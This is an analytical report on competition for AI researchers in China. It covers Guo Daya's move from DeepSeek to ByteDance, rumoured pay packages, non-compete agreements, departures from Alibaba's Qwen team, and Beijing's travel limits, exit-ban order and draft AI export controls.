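The R1 paper credits Junxiao Song with proposing GRPO and writing the first version, and Peiyi Wang and Runxin Xu with refining it. Palomar, in *My former PhD student Junxiao Song pushing the limits with DeepSeek*, also says Song proposed it. The common claim that Guo invented GRPO is wrong or misleading. Hua Hua (2026), for example, attributes it to "him and his team" in *Zhang Yiming, faithful, expressive, and elegant*. The DeepSeekMath paper that introduced GRPO has 11 authors, with Zhihong Shao first and Guo last,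 though Guo is one of four core contributors.

The other is that Guo was R1's "first author", as Tech Buzz China called him in its profile. On most scientific papers, the first author did the largest share of the work. Guo comes first among R1's 18 core contributors because the paper lists them alphabetically by first name, and "Daya" comes just before "Dejian", so his position doesn't show how much of the work he did.

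The paper's contribution notes are much better evidence, and they are very favourable to Guo. He and Peiyi Wang jointly showed that rewarding only the final result leads a model to develop long chains of reasoning, and they contributed equally to R1-Zero. Guo also helped keep reinforcement learning stable on mixture-of-experts models and was one of three people who oversaw the final phase of training.

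So Guo deserves a large share of the credit for R1's central result, but he could not have recreated R1 at ByteDance by himself. The paper credits other people with the scoring rules, the data and the training software. It also concludes that much of the ability was already latent in the pre-trained model, which had learned from a great deal of mathematics and code.

### From DeepSeek to ByteDance

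News of Guo's resignation spread in March 2026, with rumours that he was going to Baidu or ByteDance. On April 16, LatePost reported that he had joined Seed under Wu Yonghui. He became one of the people in charge of agents, at level L8 on ByteDance's staff scale, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】抖音否認前DeepSeek研究員以年薪近億元加入字節*. TMTPost's *DeepSeek产品部，交给了一个量化交易员* reports that the Shanghai news outlet The Paper later confirmed the move with several sources.

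LatePost's sources said that Guo had been thinking of leaving since October 2025. He wanted to work on agents, which were a low priority at DeepSeek. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance all approached him, and he chose ByteDance because its research plans suited him best.

This account is second-hand, and unnamed sources may prefer to talk about a researcher's interests than about money. But Alibaba's reported offer to put Guo in charge of post-training supports it, because that sounds like a bigger job than co-leading agent research. If he turned that down, the subject probably mattered to him, unless ByteDance offered much more money.

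If this was the post Zhou Hao got, Alibaba was willing to give it to either a returnee from a leading American lab or someone trained entirely in China. That would suggest the company cared more about skill than about where the person acquired it.

DeepSeek was already shifting its focus toward agents when Guo left. On March 24 it had 17 job openings, several for agent specialists, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek’s Latest Job Postings Highlight Pivot to Agentic AI* (2026). In August it released Harness, software that lets a model use tools and carry out tasks, and in October it set up a product department under Cui Tianyi, a former Wall Street trader.

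Harness seems to work well. The company Composio tested several such programs with the same model on 30 tasks in business software. Harness completed 20 tasks and Anthropic's Claude Code completed 19, but Harness used about 89,000 tokens per task, compared with 650,000 for Claude Code. DeepSeek evidently built competitive agent software without Guo, although his experience is in training models, which is a different job from building the software around them.

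### Could he earn 100 million yuan a year?

LatePost's sources described a package of cash, ByteDance stock options and "Doubao shares". If the Doubao shares kept rising, Guo's package could total several hundred million yuan after four years, or nearly 100 million a year on average. Some outlets shortened this to an annual salary of 100 million yuan.

Li Liang, a vice president of ByteDance's Douyin Group, called the report untrue that same evening. He said all technical staff at Seed have the same pay structure of cash, ByteDance options and Doubao options. The options vest over four years with "no special conditions", according to Yicai Global's (2026) summary of his remarks. Li also said Seed had not recently hired anyone on nearly 100 million yuan a year. But he added that some Seed staff could gain several hundred million yuan after four years if the business did very well.

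That is almost exactly what LatePost had reported as a possibility. Li's denial covered a salary and a special deal, but he didn't say how many options Guo received, a number that can differ greatly between people with the same pay structure.

Doubao shares are internal units whose value follows ByteDance's AI business instead of the whole company. Seed staff can take their year-end bonuses in them, according to Jiemian's *ByteDance AI staff can opt to receive bonuses in "Doubao shares"*. ByteDance raised the price 30 percent in four months, from $13.08 in April 2026 to $14.85 in June and $17.02 in August, according to The Standard's *ByteDance hikes Doubao virtual share price nearly 15pc to boost AI talent*.

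The effect on pay depends on whether an employee receives shares or options. A share is worth its full price. An option gives the right to buy a share at a fixed price, so it is worth only the increase:

gain = number of options × (final share price − fixed price)

LatePost described the equity as shares and Li described it as options, so this example covers both. It uses invented amounts and leaves out tax and ByteDance's ordinary options. Suppose a researcher gets 5 million yuan a year in cash. In one version, the package also includes Doubao shares worth 130 million yuan at the April price. In the other, it includes options to buy 205 million yuan's worth of Doubao shares at that price.

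| Doubao share price after four years | Average pay per year, with shares | Average pay per year, with options |
|---|---|---|
| $6.54 (half the April price) | 21 million yuan | 5 million yuan |
| $13.08 (no change) | 38 million yuan | 5 million yuan |
| $17.02 (the August price) | 47 million yuan | 20 million yuan |
| $37.36 (up 30 percent every year) | 98 million yuan | 100 million yuan |

The salary is 5 million yuan in every row. With options, the researcher could average 100 million yuan a year, but the options would pay nothing if the share price stayed the same. The shares gained nearly 30 percent in the year before May 2026, according to Benzinga's *TikTok Owner ByteDance Is Reportedly Offering AI Staff A Sweet Deal* (2026), so a rise of 30 percent a year isn't an absurd assumption, though four such years in a row would be exceptional. ByteDance also sets the price itself, so the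 increase doesn't show what an outside buyer would pay.

The 100 million yuan is therefore probably what Guo might receive if ByteDance's AI business does extremely well. His salary is unknown. Recruiters estimate that senior DeepSeek researchers now expect offers of at least 20 million yuan a year, which is probably a better, though rough, guide to what the package was worth when he accepted it.

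The rumoured sum matches the one for Yao Shunyu at Tencent, which Tencent also denied. The Chinese press evidently finds both figures equally believable, but neither is reliable enough to show that Chinese companies pay a star researcher trained in China as much as one from OpenAI.

### Why ByteDance wanted coding and agents

By April 2026, Doubao had 315 million monthly users, more than any other AI app in China, Hua Hua reports. But chatbots were becoming hard to tell apart, and the fastest-growing business was in agents that write software. Less than a year after its launch, Anthropic's Claude Code was bringing in revenue at a rate of $2.5 billion a year.

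ByteDance had neglected this work. People close to its teams told LatePost that each time the teams trained a code model in 2025, their superiors said it would be the last. The start-ups Zhipu and Moonshot AI had made coding a priority earlier. In early 2026, an agent nicknamed "crayfish" became a craze in China, and nearly a thousand people queued outside Tencent's headquarters for help installing it. ByteDance's main Doubao app had no visible way to use the agent.

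Seed2.0 Pro's weakness in programming was also clearer on other tests than on SWE-bench Verified. On SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test of software engineering, it scored 46.9 percent in February, compared with 55.6 for GPT-5.2, according to The Decoder. On Terminal Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, it scored 55.8 and GPT-5.2 scored 62.4. ByteDance began reorganising its agent and coding teams in early 2026 and made agents the focus of its next model.

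Guo's work on R1 is relevant to the hire, but 字母榜's column probably overrates the value of his experience with GRPO, which it describes as the most mature in the industry. DeepSeek had published the method two years earlier, and Seed had already beaten R1's AIME score with its own reasoning model. ByteDance still lacked someone with experience of both code models and large-scale reinforcement learning.

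Coding agents need both. A program can check an agent's work by running the software's tests, just as it can check the answer to a mathematics problem. The R1 paper says these tests take so long that DeepSeek did little large-scale reinforcement learning on software engineering tasks, and R1 was not much better at them than its predecessor. R1 also couldn't use tools such as a search engine. The paper leaves both problems to later versions.

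The computing power needed to solve them may help explain why Guo wanted an employer with plenty of it. R1-Zero produced about 5.3 million answers in training. If each had been an attempt to repair a piece of software, and testing each one had taken ten minutes, the tests alone would have taken one machine about 100 years. A company can spread this work over thousands of machines if it chooses to commit them. According to TMTPost, ByteDance was willing to give him the resources to concentrate on agents.

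Little is public about what Guo has done since. In October, TMTPost only repeated the April reports' description of his job. Seed reorganised in August and gave its office products team responsibility for agents in Doubao and a sister product, Dola, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reorganizes Seed foundation-model team amid reported 5 trillion-parameter model plans* (2026). Guo could work on that team, but Seed's reinforcement learning department would suit him just as well.

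In November, ByteDance was preparing to release a personal agent, codenamed Spell, that can plan and carry out tasks across several apps. City News Service attributes it to the Doubao assistant and dialogue teams, so Guo may have had no direct part in it. Seed2.1 also reveals little about his work, because it came out in June, about two months after reports of his arrival. A later Seed model that closed the gap in software engineering would be better evidence that hiring him had helped, especially if ByteDance published a list of contributors as detailed as the one in the R1 paper.

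## How do Chinese AI companies compete for each other's researchers?

Chinese AI companies try to win each other's researchers with higher pay, stock and more senior posts. They try to keep their own with stock options that vest over several years and non-compete agreements. They probably recruit more people from each other than from the United States. But the best-known departures of 2026, from Alibaba's Qwen, seem to have resulted more from a reorganisation than from a rival's offer.

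### Who moved where

The largest reported movement is from ByteDance to Tencent. About 70 technical employees left ByteDance's Seed team in the year to April 2026, and nearly 30 of them joined Tencent, according to KrASIA's *ByteDance's Seed team loses 70 staff*. ChinaTechNews traces the figures to the Chinese outlet Jiemian, so the reports probably repeat the same count. Neither article includes a reply from ByteDance.

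The Chinese site Leifeng had a much lower count, of at least seven people who had left Seed in 2025, according to TMTPost's *Meta and ByteDance Escalate AI Talent War in Silicon Valley* (November 2025). Leifeng may have counted only prominent people. Rivals hadn't recruited all seven, since one reportedly stepped down for family reasons and ByteDance dismissed another. Some of Jiemian's 70 probably left for similar reasons.

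Even 70 departures is a small loss for a department of Seed's size. Estimates of its staff range from about 1,000 to nearly 2,000, so the yearly departure rate is 3.5 to 7 percent. The rate could be higher if Jiemian missed people who left quietly.

Other researchers have left large companies to start their own. The South Korean site OhmyNews describes three who did so in the first half of 2026: Lin Junyang of Qwen, Wang Yunhe of Huawei and Gu Quanquan, who ran Seed's work on AI for science. Gu's team built SeedFold, which predicts the structure of biological molecules. OhmyNews argues that Gu left because ByteDance had no plans to turn this work into a business, though it doesn't quote Gu saying so.

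| Person | Left | Went to | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou Chang | Alibaba, Qwen | ByteDance Seed | Autumn 2024 |
| Lin Junyang | Alibaba, Qwen | Own start-up, Pragmatik Labs | March 2026 |
| Yu Bowen | Alibaba, Qwen | ByteDance Seed | March 2026 |
| Wang Yunhe | Huawei, Pangu models | Own start-up | March 2026 |
| Guo Daya | DeepSeek | ByteDance Seed | Spring 2026 |
| Gu Quanquan | ByteDance Seed | Own start-up | June 2026 |
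| Wu Tian | Baidu Research | Sany, a machinery maker | October 2026 |
| Feng Jiashi | ByteDance Seed | Tencent | By November 2026 |

### Cash, stock and whole teams

Tencent has offered senior people at competitors up to double their pay, according to a South China Morning Post report summarised in OODA Loop's *Chinese firms Bytedance and Tencent reportedly offer massive 150% pay increases*. ByteDance increased its bonus budget by 35 percent and its budget for raises by 150 percent.

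ChinaTechNews reports that in late 2025 an unnamed large company offered core engineers at the leading model start-ups three times their salaries. The start-ups raised pay to around 10 million yuan a year to keep them. Start-ups used to offer less cash than big companies and make up for it with stock options, but some now match the big companies' cash and add equity and more freedom.

They can afford this because they employ so few people. A start-up with 12 core engineers on 10 million yuan each would spend 120 million yuan a year, or about $18 million. Lianhe Zaobao reported that Pragmatik Labs, Lin's company, raised $220 million in its first round at a valuation of $2 billion. That would pay 12 such engineers for about 12 years, although much of the money will go on computing. By November the valuation had reached $5 billion, according to TechNode's *Ex-Qwen chief’s Pragmatik Labs raises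 funding at $5 billion valuation* (2026).

Tencent was among the investors in Pragmatik's first round, so it has a stake in the work of Lin, Alibaba's former technical lead, without having hired him. Tencent may also lose some staff to Pragmatik. 聯合新聞網's *阿里千問前負責人傳創業 估值20億美元開啟融資鎖定這個賽道* relays a report that Lin had recruited several people from ByteDance, Tencent and overseas.

A company can also hire a leader and then the people who worked for them. When ByteDance recruited Zhou Chang from Alibaba, more than ten colleagues reportedly came too, many to senior posts. Zhou moved up two levels and got several times his old pay, according to TechNode (2024). This harms the old employer more than the same number of unrelated resignations would, because its rival gains a team that already knows how to work together.

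ByteDance relies mainly on stock to keep its AI staff from leaving for rivals. Semafor's *China's AI talent war heats up* reports that the company has given them special options. These Doubao options vest over four years. Anyone who leaves early presumably gives up the unvested options, so a rival has to compensate them for the loss.

Suppose a researcher receives 40 million yuan of Doubao equity, a quarter of which vests each year, and considers leaving after the first year. The cost of leaving depends on whether the equity is shares or options to buy at the original price:

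| Change in the Doubao price after one year | Unvested shares | Gain on unvested options |
|---|---|---|
| Up 30% | 39 million yuan | 9 million yuan |
| No change | 30 million yuan | 0 |
| Down 30% | 21 million yuan | 0 |

Options make leaving expensive only while the share price is rising, whereas shares do so even in a bad year. Because the plan depends on Doubao alone, a disappointing year for that business would make everyone at Seed cheaper to hire away at once.

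### Non-compete agreements

China's Labour Contract Law allows an employer to bar senior managers, senior technical staff and others who know its secrets from joining a competitor for up to two years after they leave. The employer must pay them monthly during the ban. If the contract doesn't set an amount, a 2020 interpretation by the Supreme People's Court sets it at 30 percent of the employee's average monthly pay over the previous year, or the local minimum wage if that is higher. An employee who breaks the agreement may owe damages under the contract, and the employer can still hold them to the rest of the ban.

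For a researcher on 2.4 million yuan a year, 30 percent is 60,000 yuan a month, or 1.44 million over two years. If a rival is offering 10 million a year, waiting out the ban would cost the researcher more than 18 million yuan. The rival could therefore easily afford to contribute to any damages. Two years is also a long time in AI research, so many researchers would probably rather risk breaking the ban.

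Employers can accidentally lose the protection of a non-compete agreement. Chambers' *Employment 2025* (2025), a legal guide, describes an employee who failed to make the reports the agreement required. The employer stopped paying compensation from the second month. After more than three months without payment, the employee ended the agreement, which the court's interpretation allows if the employer is to blame. The arbitration commission and the two courts that heard the case disagreed about who was right. An employer that wants to enforce an agreement should probably keep paying while it disputes the employee's conduct.

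Alibaba reportedly began arbitration against Zhou Chang in November 2024, alleging that the move to ByteDance broke a non-compete agreement. Whatever the outcome, Zhou was leading Seed's work on multimodal interaction and world models in June 2026, according to Tech Buzz China's *ZHOU Chang (周畅)* (2026).

Eight days after Yu Bowen's resignation from Alibaba became public, etnet relayed mainland reports that Yu had joined Seed as head of post-training for its visual and multimodal team, which works in Zhou's area. Alibaba may have had no agreement with Yu or decided not to enforce one.

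### Why did Lin Junyang and Yu Bowen leave Qwen?

Lin had led Qwen's technical work since 2022, and at 32 he was the youngest person at P10, one of Alibaba's highest technical ranks. Like Guo Daya, he had built his career in China. He joined Alibaba in 2019 after a master's degree in linguistics at Peking University. He resigned on March 3, 2026, and announced it on X. Yu, the head of post-training, left at the same time. Hui Binyuan, who led Qwen's coding models, had gone to Meta in January.

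The best-supported explanation for Lin stepping down as Qwen's tech lead is a reorganisation. Qwen had its own pre-training, post-training and infrastructure teams and worked on language, images and code. Tongyi Lab, the Alibaba research department that included Qwen, planned to split it by function and merge the parts with the lab's other teams. Lin would have managed much less, according to LatePost's reporting, summarised in English in Geopolitechs' *Inside the Stepping Down of Qwen’s Tech Lead* (2026).

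The plan had a reasonable argument behind it, since Qwen had started building image and speech models although other teams at Tongyi Lab already made them, and Alibaba was paying for some of the same work twice. But Lin had argued for a year that the people working on pre-training, post-training and infrastructure should work more closely together. For example, a single team can more easily trace a flaw that appears in post-training back to the pre-training data.

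Other accounts describe a wider dispute over internal competition and resources. In Yicai's *Qwen AI Head's Departure Is Linked to Intense Internal Race, Insider Says*, a source says that Alibaba has teams compete on the same project, and that Lin's rival was Steven Hoi, an AI scholar who had joined in February 2025. Qwen's core team had slightly more than 100 people, a small fraction of Seed's staff, according to Cheng in *Alibaba scrambles after sudden departure of Qwen tech lead*. At an emergency meeting on March 4, employees asked why outside customers could easily buy computing power from Alibaba while its own researchers didn't have enough.

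Alibaba rejected another theory, that managers had given the team commercial targets. It told China Daily (*Alibaba steps up focus on Qwen LLM*, 2026) that it had never judged the team by measures such as daily users, that the team was stable, and that there had been no "collective resignation". Whether that last claim is true depends partly on how the term is defined, since several other team members announced that they were leaving and some younger researchers reportedly resigned on the same day.

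Executives told the meeting that the reorganisation was an expansion and would bring more resources, and Jiang Fang, the chief people officer, admitted that they had explained it badly. This supports the view that the plan upset the team, although Lin hasn't publicly confirmed that it was why he left. He also had alternatives, because investors and large companies had already approached him.

Alibaba then moved Tongyi Lab into a new business group on March 16 and created a division called Token Foundry on June 8, led by Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, according to Chen (2026) in *Alibaba forges Token Foundry as it hammers AI ambitions into shape*. Zhou Jingren, who had run Tongyi Lab when it planned to split Qwen, became chief scientist and head of a new research institute, according to 聯合新聞網's *阿里巴巴AI架構再調整！成立Token Foundry事業部 CEO吳泳銘直管*. Anyone who had stayed at Qwen because they accepted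 the March plan had to adjust to a different structure by summer.

An investor told 36Kr, the Chinese outlet behind Cheng's article, that Qwen could lose six months to a year if the whole group left. Analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence expected little effect on Alibaba's AI development, according to Business Standard's *Alibaba Group's AI wizard who warned of US-China tech gap steps down*. Alibaba has kept releasing models, including Qwen3.7-Plus in June and Qwen4-Max on November 16, according to IT之家's *阿里巴巴 CEO 吴泳铭：千问已在平头哥芯片训练下一代模型* (2026). The analysts look closer to the truth so far, though Lin's team might have finished Qwen4 sooner.

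### Do returnees fill the empty posts?

Zhou Hao, a returnee, joined Alibaba two months before Yu left. He worked briefly in another unit before moving to Tongyi Lab, and by March there were rumours that he would take over Lin's team. Alibaba insiders told the Chinese press that the company wanted to bring in more technical talent, which meant changing Lin's responsibilities, and that Lin resigned after several rounds of talks. Hiring from abroad may therefore have helped to create the vacancy at Qwen.

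Alibaba promoted one of its own researchers to the top job. Zhou Jingren filled in at first, while Liu Dayiheng ran pre-training and temporarily looked after post-training and coding, according to the Chinese site DoNews. In September the programme for Alibaba's annual cloud conference listed Liu as head of Qwen's language models. Liu has a doctorate from Sichuan University, joined Alibaba in 2021, and put the team's questions to management at the emergency meeting in March.

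Zhou Hao did get the post-training job. On November 27, Qwen denied an online report that he had quit, and it threatened to sue the publisher, which had also written his given name with the wrong character, according to 凤凰网's *千问Qwen后训练负责人周浩离职？* (2026). Qwen complained of a run of false stories about its team. Some of the turnover reported in the Chinese press is evidently invented, so any count based on news reports may be unreliable.

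Tencent's experience is similar. Tian Yonglong arrived from OpenAI months before Bo Liefeng, the former multimodal head, prepared to leave. Pang Tianyu, who stayed less than nine months, had come from Sea AI Lab in Singapore, according to VietTimes' *Doanh nghiệp Trung Quốc tung đãi ngộ gì để nhân tài AI*. Companies seem to hire people with foreign experience when they want to change how a team works, and some of the existing staff then leave.

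### Is DeepSeek more stable?

DeepSeek probably keeps most of its researchers, but recruiters may exaggerate how unusual that is. A partner at Bosi Talent said DeepSeek and Moonshot AI were far more stable than the big companies, and that core staff had rarely left DeepSeek until one person recently quit to start a company. That is hard to reconcile with the departures of Luo Fuli, Wang Bingxuan, Ruan Chong and Guo Daya.

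An analysis of 27 DeepSeek papers found that 87 percent of the early cohort was still at the company. Retention can be this high even when the press regularly reports departures. For example, a lab with 200 researchers that loses 5 percent of them a year loses ten people. If five of the ten are well known, the press has a new departure to report about every ten weeks, while the 190 who stay get no coverage. If Guo were the only one of R1's 18 core contributors to leave, DeepSeek would still have 94 percent of them.

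Comparing the 87 percent with other companies' figures also requires knowing the period it covers. DeepSeek lost about 7 percent of the cohort a year if the losses occurred over two years, or about 4.5 percent a year if they occurred over three. Seed's reported losses come to 3.5 to 7 percent. These figures don't show that DeepSeek is better at keeping people, although the Seed figure is more likely to be too low. A fair comparison would follow everyone on both companies' author lists from the same date.

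### Domestic moves and returns from America

More than 100 senior engineers and executives left China's big internet companies in the year to November 2026, according to a Tech Planet article summarised by ChinaTechNews. They include a product executive who founded a start-up and Wu Tian, who went to lead AI research at a machinery maker. The total is about three times the headhunters' 30-odd placements from the United States, but the headhunters counted only researchers, over a period that ended in April.

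Jiemian's count is a better comparison because it covers nearly the same twelve months. In that time Tencent hired nearly 30 people from Seed, about as many as the three headhunters moved from the United States to all their Chinese clients.

Someone who returns from OpenAI adds to China's supply of researchers, unlike an engineer who moves from ByteDance's Seed to Tencent. But the domestic move may matter more to the two companies, because Tencent gains an engineer and its competitor loses one. That engineer also knows how to train a large model with the chips a Chinese company can get. A returnee's experience is harder to find in China, which helps explain why Tencent and ByteDance gave Yao Shunyu and Wu Yonghui so much authority. One person who sets the direction for a large department can easily have more influence than 30 engineers in it.

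Departures also hurt small labs more than large ones. Thirty people would be at most 3 percent of Seed's staff but almost a third of Qwen's core team. A lab as small as Qwen probably gains more from keeping its team leaders than from hiring one or two people from California, especially if the new hires cause those leaders to leave.

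## Do researchers also leave China for US companies, and does Beijing let them?

Some researchers leave Chinese employers for American companies. The known cases mostly involve Meta, but nobody has published a count. Beijing has no general ban on AI researchers leaving, but since early 2026 it has required some of the most important people at private AI companies to get permission before they travel abroad. In September it gained a clearer legal power to stop citizens who break its technology export rules from leaving the country.

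### Who has left for America

The Financial Times feature doesn't give the number of AI engineers Meta hired from Alibaba. Hui Binyuan, who left Qwen for Meta in January 2026, could be one of them. Qiao Siyuan moved from ByteDance to Meta.

The best-documented case is Wu Yi, who returned to China after working at OpenAI and became an assistant professor at Tsinghua in 2020. In mid-April 2026 he left for Meta's superintelligence lab, according to The Business Times. Tsinghua was reluctant to lose him, and the talks reportedly went on for months. He moved partly because Meta offered generous terms and partly because he had difficulty adapting to Tsinghua.

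Lin Shen, who earned a doctorate in AI in Singapore, told the same reporters that returnees often face fierce competition and complicated relationships at work. A professor may want to do frontier research while their students only want a degree. Such disappointments could send people back to America even if Chinese pay keeps rising.

American companies also recruit openly. When Lin Junyang and several colleagues left Qwen in March 2026, Omar Sanseviero of Google DeepMind posted on X inviting "Qwen friends" to get in touch if they wanted "a new home", TechNode reported. The post is evidence of Google's interest, but it doesn't show whether anyone accepted. Neither Lin nor Yu Bowen went to Google.

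Jiemian's count of departures from Seed in the year to April 2026 includes about 40 people who did not join Tencent. If the count is complete, no more than that left Seed for American companies. The true number is probably much smaller, since some joined Chinese start-ups or left for personal reasons.

The Chinese-born share of Meta's superintelligence team is a poor measure of how many researchers leave China for US companies. A team member born in Beijing may have earned a doctorate at Stanford and joined from OpenAI without ever working in China. The Carnegie data have the same limitation. InfoCom reports that they still show America as the leading destination for researchers who work abroad, but many of these researchers moved as students.

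### From advice to permission

Beijing began by advising leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, the Wall Street Journal reported in March 2025. Officials were concerned about national security and the risk of leaking information, but they did not ban the trips. Some engineers at private companies also had to report their foreign travel plans, though they didn't necessarily need approval.

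By May 2026 the Chinese government had begun to require certain people at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before travelling, according to Bloomberg reporting in The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. Officials choose people by their importance to the country, not simply by rank or employer, so a young researcher with rare knowledge could need approval when their manager does not.

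In September Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also need approval, even for short trips. Officials had already notified several people and planned to add more over time, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). It was unclear whether the requirement applied to the families of everyone on the earlier list.

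China has long controlled the travel of nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and executives of state companies. State companies are known to keep their senior executives' passports. Bloomberg has reported that people at private AI companies need permission to travel, which is milder if officials usually grant it, but nobody outside the government knows how often they do. Bloomberg relied on unnamed people, and the industry ministry didn't respond to its questions.

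### Manus and MiroMind

The case that most alarmed the industry involved the sale of Manus, an AI agent company that started in China. In July 2025 it moved to Singapore and closed its Chinese operations. A person close to Manus told Lianhe Zaobao that one reason for the move was scrutiny from Washington after the company took money from Benchmark, an American venture capital firm. The other reason was that Manus relied on Anthropic's Claude models, which Anthropic had stopped offering to Chinese users.

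In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus for about $2 billion. China's commerce ministry reviewed the deal, and the national planning agency then led a security review. Regulators thought Manus had harmed the national interest by taking 40 core technical staff and related data out of China. In March 2026 the press reported that China had barred Manus's chief executive from leaving the country, and reports say the chief scientist was barred too.

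China blocked the acquisition in April and ordered Meta to undo it. In May the founders were considering raising about $1 billion from outside investors to buy the company back, according to *China is increasingly keeping its best AI talent to itself* (2026). By October, ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) described the deal as reversed. It is unclear whether the two executives are free to travel again.

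The relocation of the 40 people helps explain why Beijing reacted so strongly. It took more technical staff out of China than the three headhunters say they brought back from the United States in a year. Because the staff moved as a team and took their data, Meta would have gained far more than from 40 separate hires. For the same reason, the case is weak evidence of how China would treat one engineer who resigned and took a job in California.

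MiroMind, an AI company backed by Chen Tianqiao, founder of the Chinese internet company Shanda, arranged Japanese and Singaporean work visas for some of its Chinese researchers so they could use computing power abroad. Dai Jifeng, a co-founder who also teaches at Tsinghua, reportedly left after opposing the plan to move staff. In March 2026, Chinese regulators warned MiroMind about moving technical staff overseas.

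Chen then put a "firewall" between the Chinese and global businesses. Staff can't share code across it, and fewer people and less data move between them. Chen had hoped to combine Chinese and foreign talent, but concluded that companies now have little choice but to pick a side. MiroMind's researchers were leaving China to get computing power, which is scarcer there partly because of American chip controls, and Chinese policy then made it harder for them to leave.

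### Who can China bar from leaving?

The new legal power is in State Council Order No. 841, a regulation on entering and leaving China that took effect on September 15, 2026. Article 4, in the text published by Xinhua, allows officials to bar Chinese citizens from leaving on three grounds:

| Ground | Who decides | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative detention for illegal border crossing or for obtaining travel documents by fraud | Immigration authorities | 6 months to 3 years after the penalty ends |
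| Illegal activity abroad that endangers national security and interests | Central government departments, or the person's provincial government after embassy or similar checks | 6 months to 3 years after returning to China |
| Breach of export control, technology trade or similar rules that may endanger industrial or technological security | Commerce ministry and other central departments | No period stated |

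Some press coverage gets the last row wrong. For example, NDTV Profit's *China's New Travel Rules Explained* applies the three-year maximum to technology cases, but the order sets no maximum for them, so a ban could last a few weeks or many years. The harm also only has to be possible, because the order covers a breach that "may" endanger the country's technology.

This ground requires a breach. Song and Guan (2026), who analysed the order for the law firm Han Kun, conclude that officials can't use it against someone only because of their occupation or employer. It is therefore narrower than the approval list, which can apply to people who have broken no rule. For a leading DeepSeek researcher who wants to interview at Meta, the list is probably the more immediate obstacle.

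Officials normally have to tell people in writing why they can't leave and how to appeal, unless doing so might affect national security or a criminal investigation. In ETV Bharat's *China Can Block Citizens From Leaving The Country Over National Security* (2026), Georgetown law professor Mark Jia warned that China defines national security so broadly that people could easily lose even these basic protections. National Law Review's *China Links Export Controls to Exit Bans* (2026) found that the government had issued no detailed rules at the time on how to apply the technology ground for exit bans.

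Officials told Xinhua that they wanted to deal with people who leave in breach of the rules and then illegally transfer technology abroad. The Los Angeles Times' *China can block citizens from leaving the country over national security* (2026) reports that China's internet regulator also said the order isn't aimed at ordinary citizens with legitimate reasons to travel. These statements plausibly describe the main targets, but they don't limit what the order's text permits.

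The 2013 exit and entry law already allowed bans on national security grounds, so the power isn't entirely new. CISTEC (2026), a Japanese trade-security organisation, argues that the order provides a clear legal basis for bans like the one reported in the Manus case.

Article 4 applies to a returnee with an American green card, who is still a Chinese citizen. It generally doesn't apply to a returnee who has become an American citizen, because China doesn't recognise dual nationality and that person has usually lost Chinese nationality. Officials can still stop a foreigner from leaving under other rules, for instance if the person is a suspect in a criminal case.

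Exit bans have become much more common in China, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI. The rights group Safeguard Defenders found that they appeared in 7.3 percent of civil verdicts in the Supreme Court's database in 2025, compared with about 0.23 percent in 2019. The rise suggests that Chinese authorities now use exit bans routinely, but it is almost no evidence about AI researchers, because civil verdicts deal with private disputes.

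### Does changing employer count as an export?

The export controls that China proposed on October 16, 2026 could affect someone who takes unpublished technology to a foreign employer, although they don't mention researchers who change jobs. A breach of the technology export rules can also be grounds for an exit ban.

The draft would add 23 AI technologies to a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. For large models, the licence requirement covers the weights (the numbers a model learns in training), source code, architecture and methods for more efficient training. It applies if the model meets any one of three tests:

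- training took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters
- the model ranks in the world's top ten on certain measures

No released Chinese model had reached the first threshold by October 20. The largest had used roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations, about a fifth of the threshold, according to estimates cited by ChinaTalk. Only four, including Kimi K3, had passed 2 trillion parameters. The ranking test could cover many more, because the draft doesn't name a ranking organisation and counts measures as different as safety and training efficiency.

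According to the commerce ministry's explanation, reprinted by IT之家, the main question is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. Technology already made public through an open-source release or a research paper would be exempt.

Suppose a researcher in Beijing who helped train a 2.4-trillion-parameter model accepts a job at Meta in California. Her company has released the model's weights but kept the training code secret.

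| What she takes with her | Would the draft restrict it? |
|---|---|
| General skill and published methods such as GRPO | Probably not |
| The released weights | No, because they are public |
| A copy of the secret training code | Probably, unless she had a licence |
| An unpublished training method she remembers | Unclear |

The uncertainty about what she remembers comes from an older rule, China's Technology Import and Export Regulations. They define an export as a transfer out of China through trade, investment or technical cooperation, and their examples include technical secrets and technical services. An ordinary job isn't obviously any of these, but officials could argue that a foreign company is buying a secret method if it hires someone because they know it.

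The separate Export Control Law also covers Chinese citizens who provide controlled items, including technical data, to foreign organisations. It applies to military, nuclear and dual-use technology and other items related to national security. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) points out that the AI catalogue isn't part of the dual-use system. The law would therefore affect an AI researcher only if their technology were also controlled under it.

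The lawyers Song and Guan advise companies to check export controls, confidentiality and data rules before an employee joins an overseas competitor. They also suggest considering whether conversations or remote access could transfer controlled technology.

The licence requirement for these technologies is only a proposal. Public comments closed on November 15, and the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) warns companies not to treat the draft restrictions, or the planned exemptions, as in force. But a temporary duty to register exports of the listed technologies began on October 16. Exporters have to register when they transfer ownership of the technology abroad, license it for use abroad, or pass control of it to a foreign owner. Hiring isn't one of these cases, although the ministry can add others.

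ChinaTalk sees the change-of-control case as a response to Manus. A company could no longer avoid the rules by moving its registration to Singapore before a sale. This supports the view that the proposal is mainly about companies and their technology and affects individual researchers only marginally.

China's older export controls may already apply to some AI work. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that China added algorithms to its export-control catalogue in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its American assets were sold. These controls could apply to a researcher who leaves with a secret recommendation algorithm even before the new list is final.

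An exit ban also can't stop a researcher who has already moved to California. But if she visited China and officials decided that she had illegally transferred technology, they could prevent her from returning to her job.

### Are the limits narrow, and do they work?

Dai Mingjie, a public policy researcher at South China University of Technology, calls China's controls defensive and limited. Dai says that China is protecting its own technology and people, not taking other countries', and that major powers now commonly screen the movement of key people and technology.

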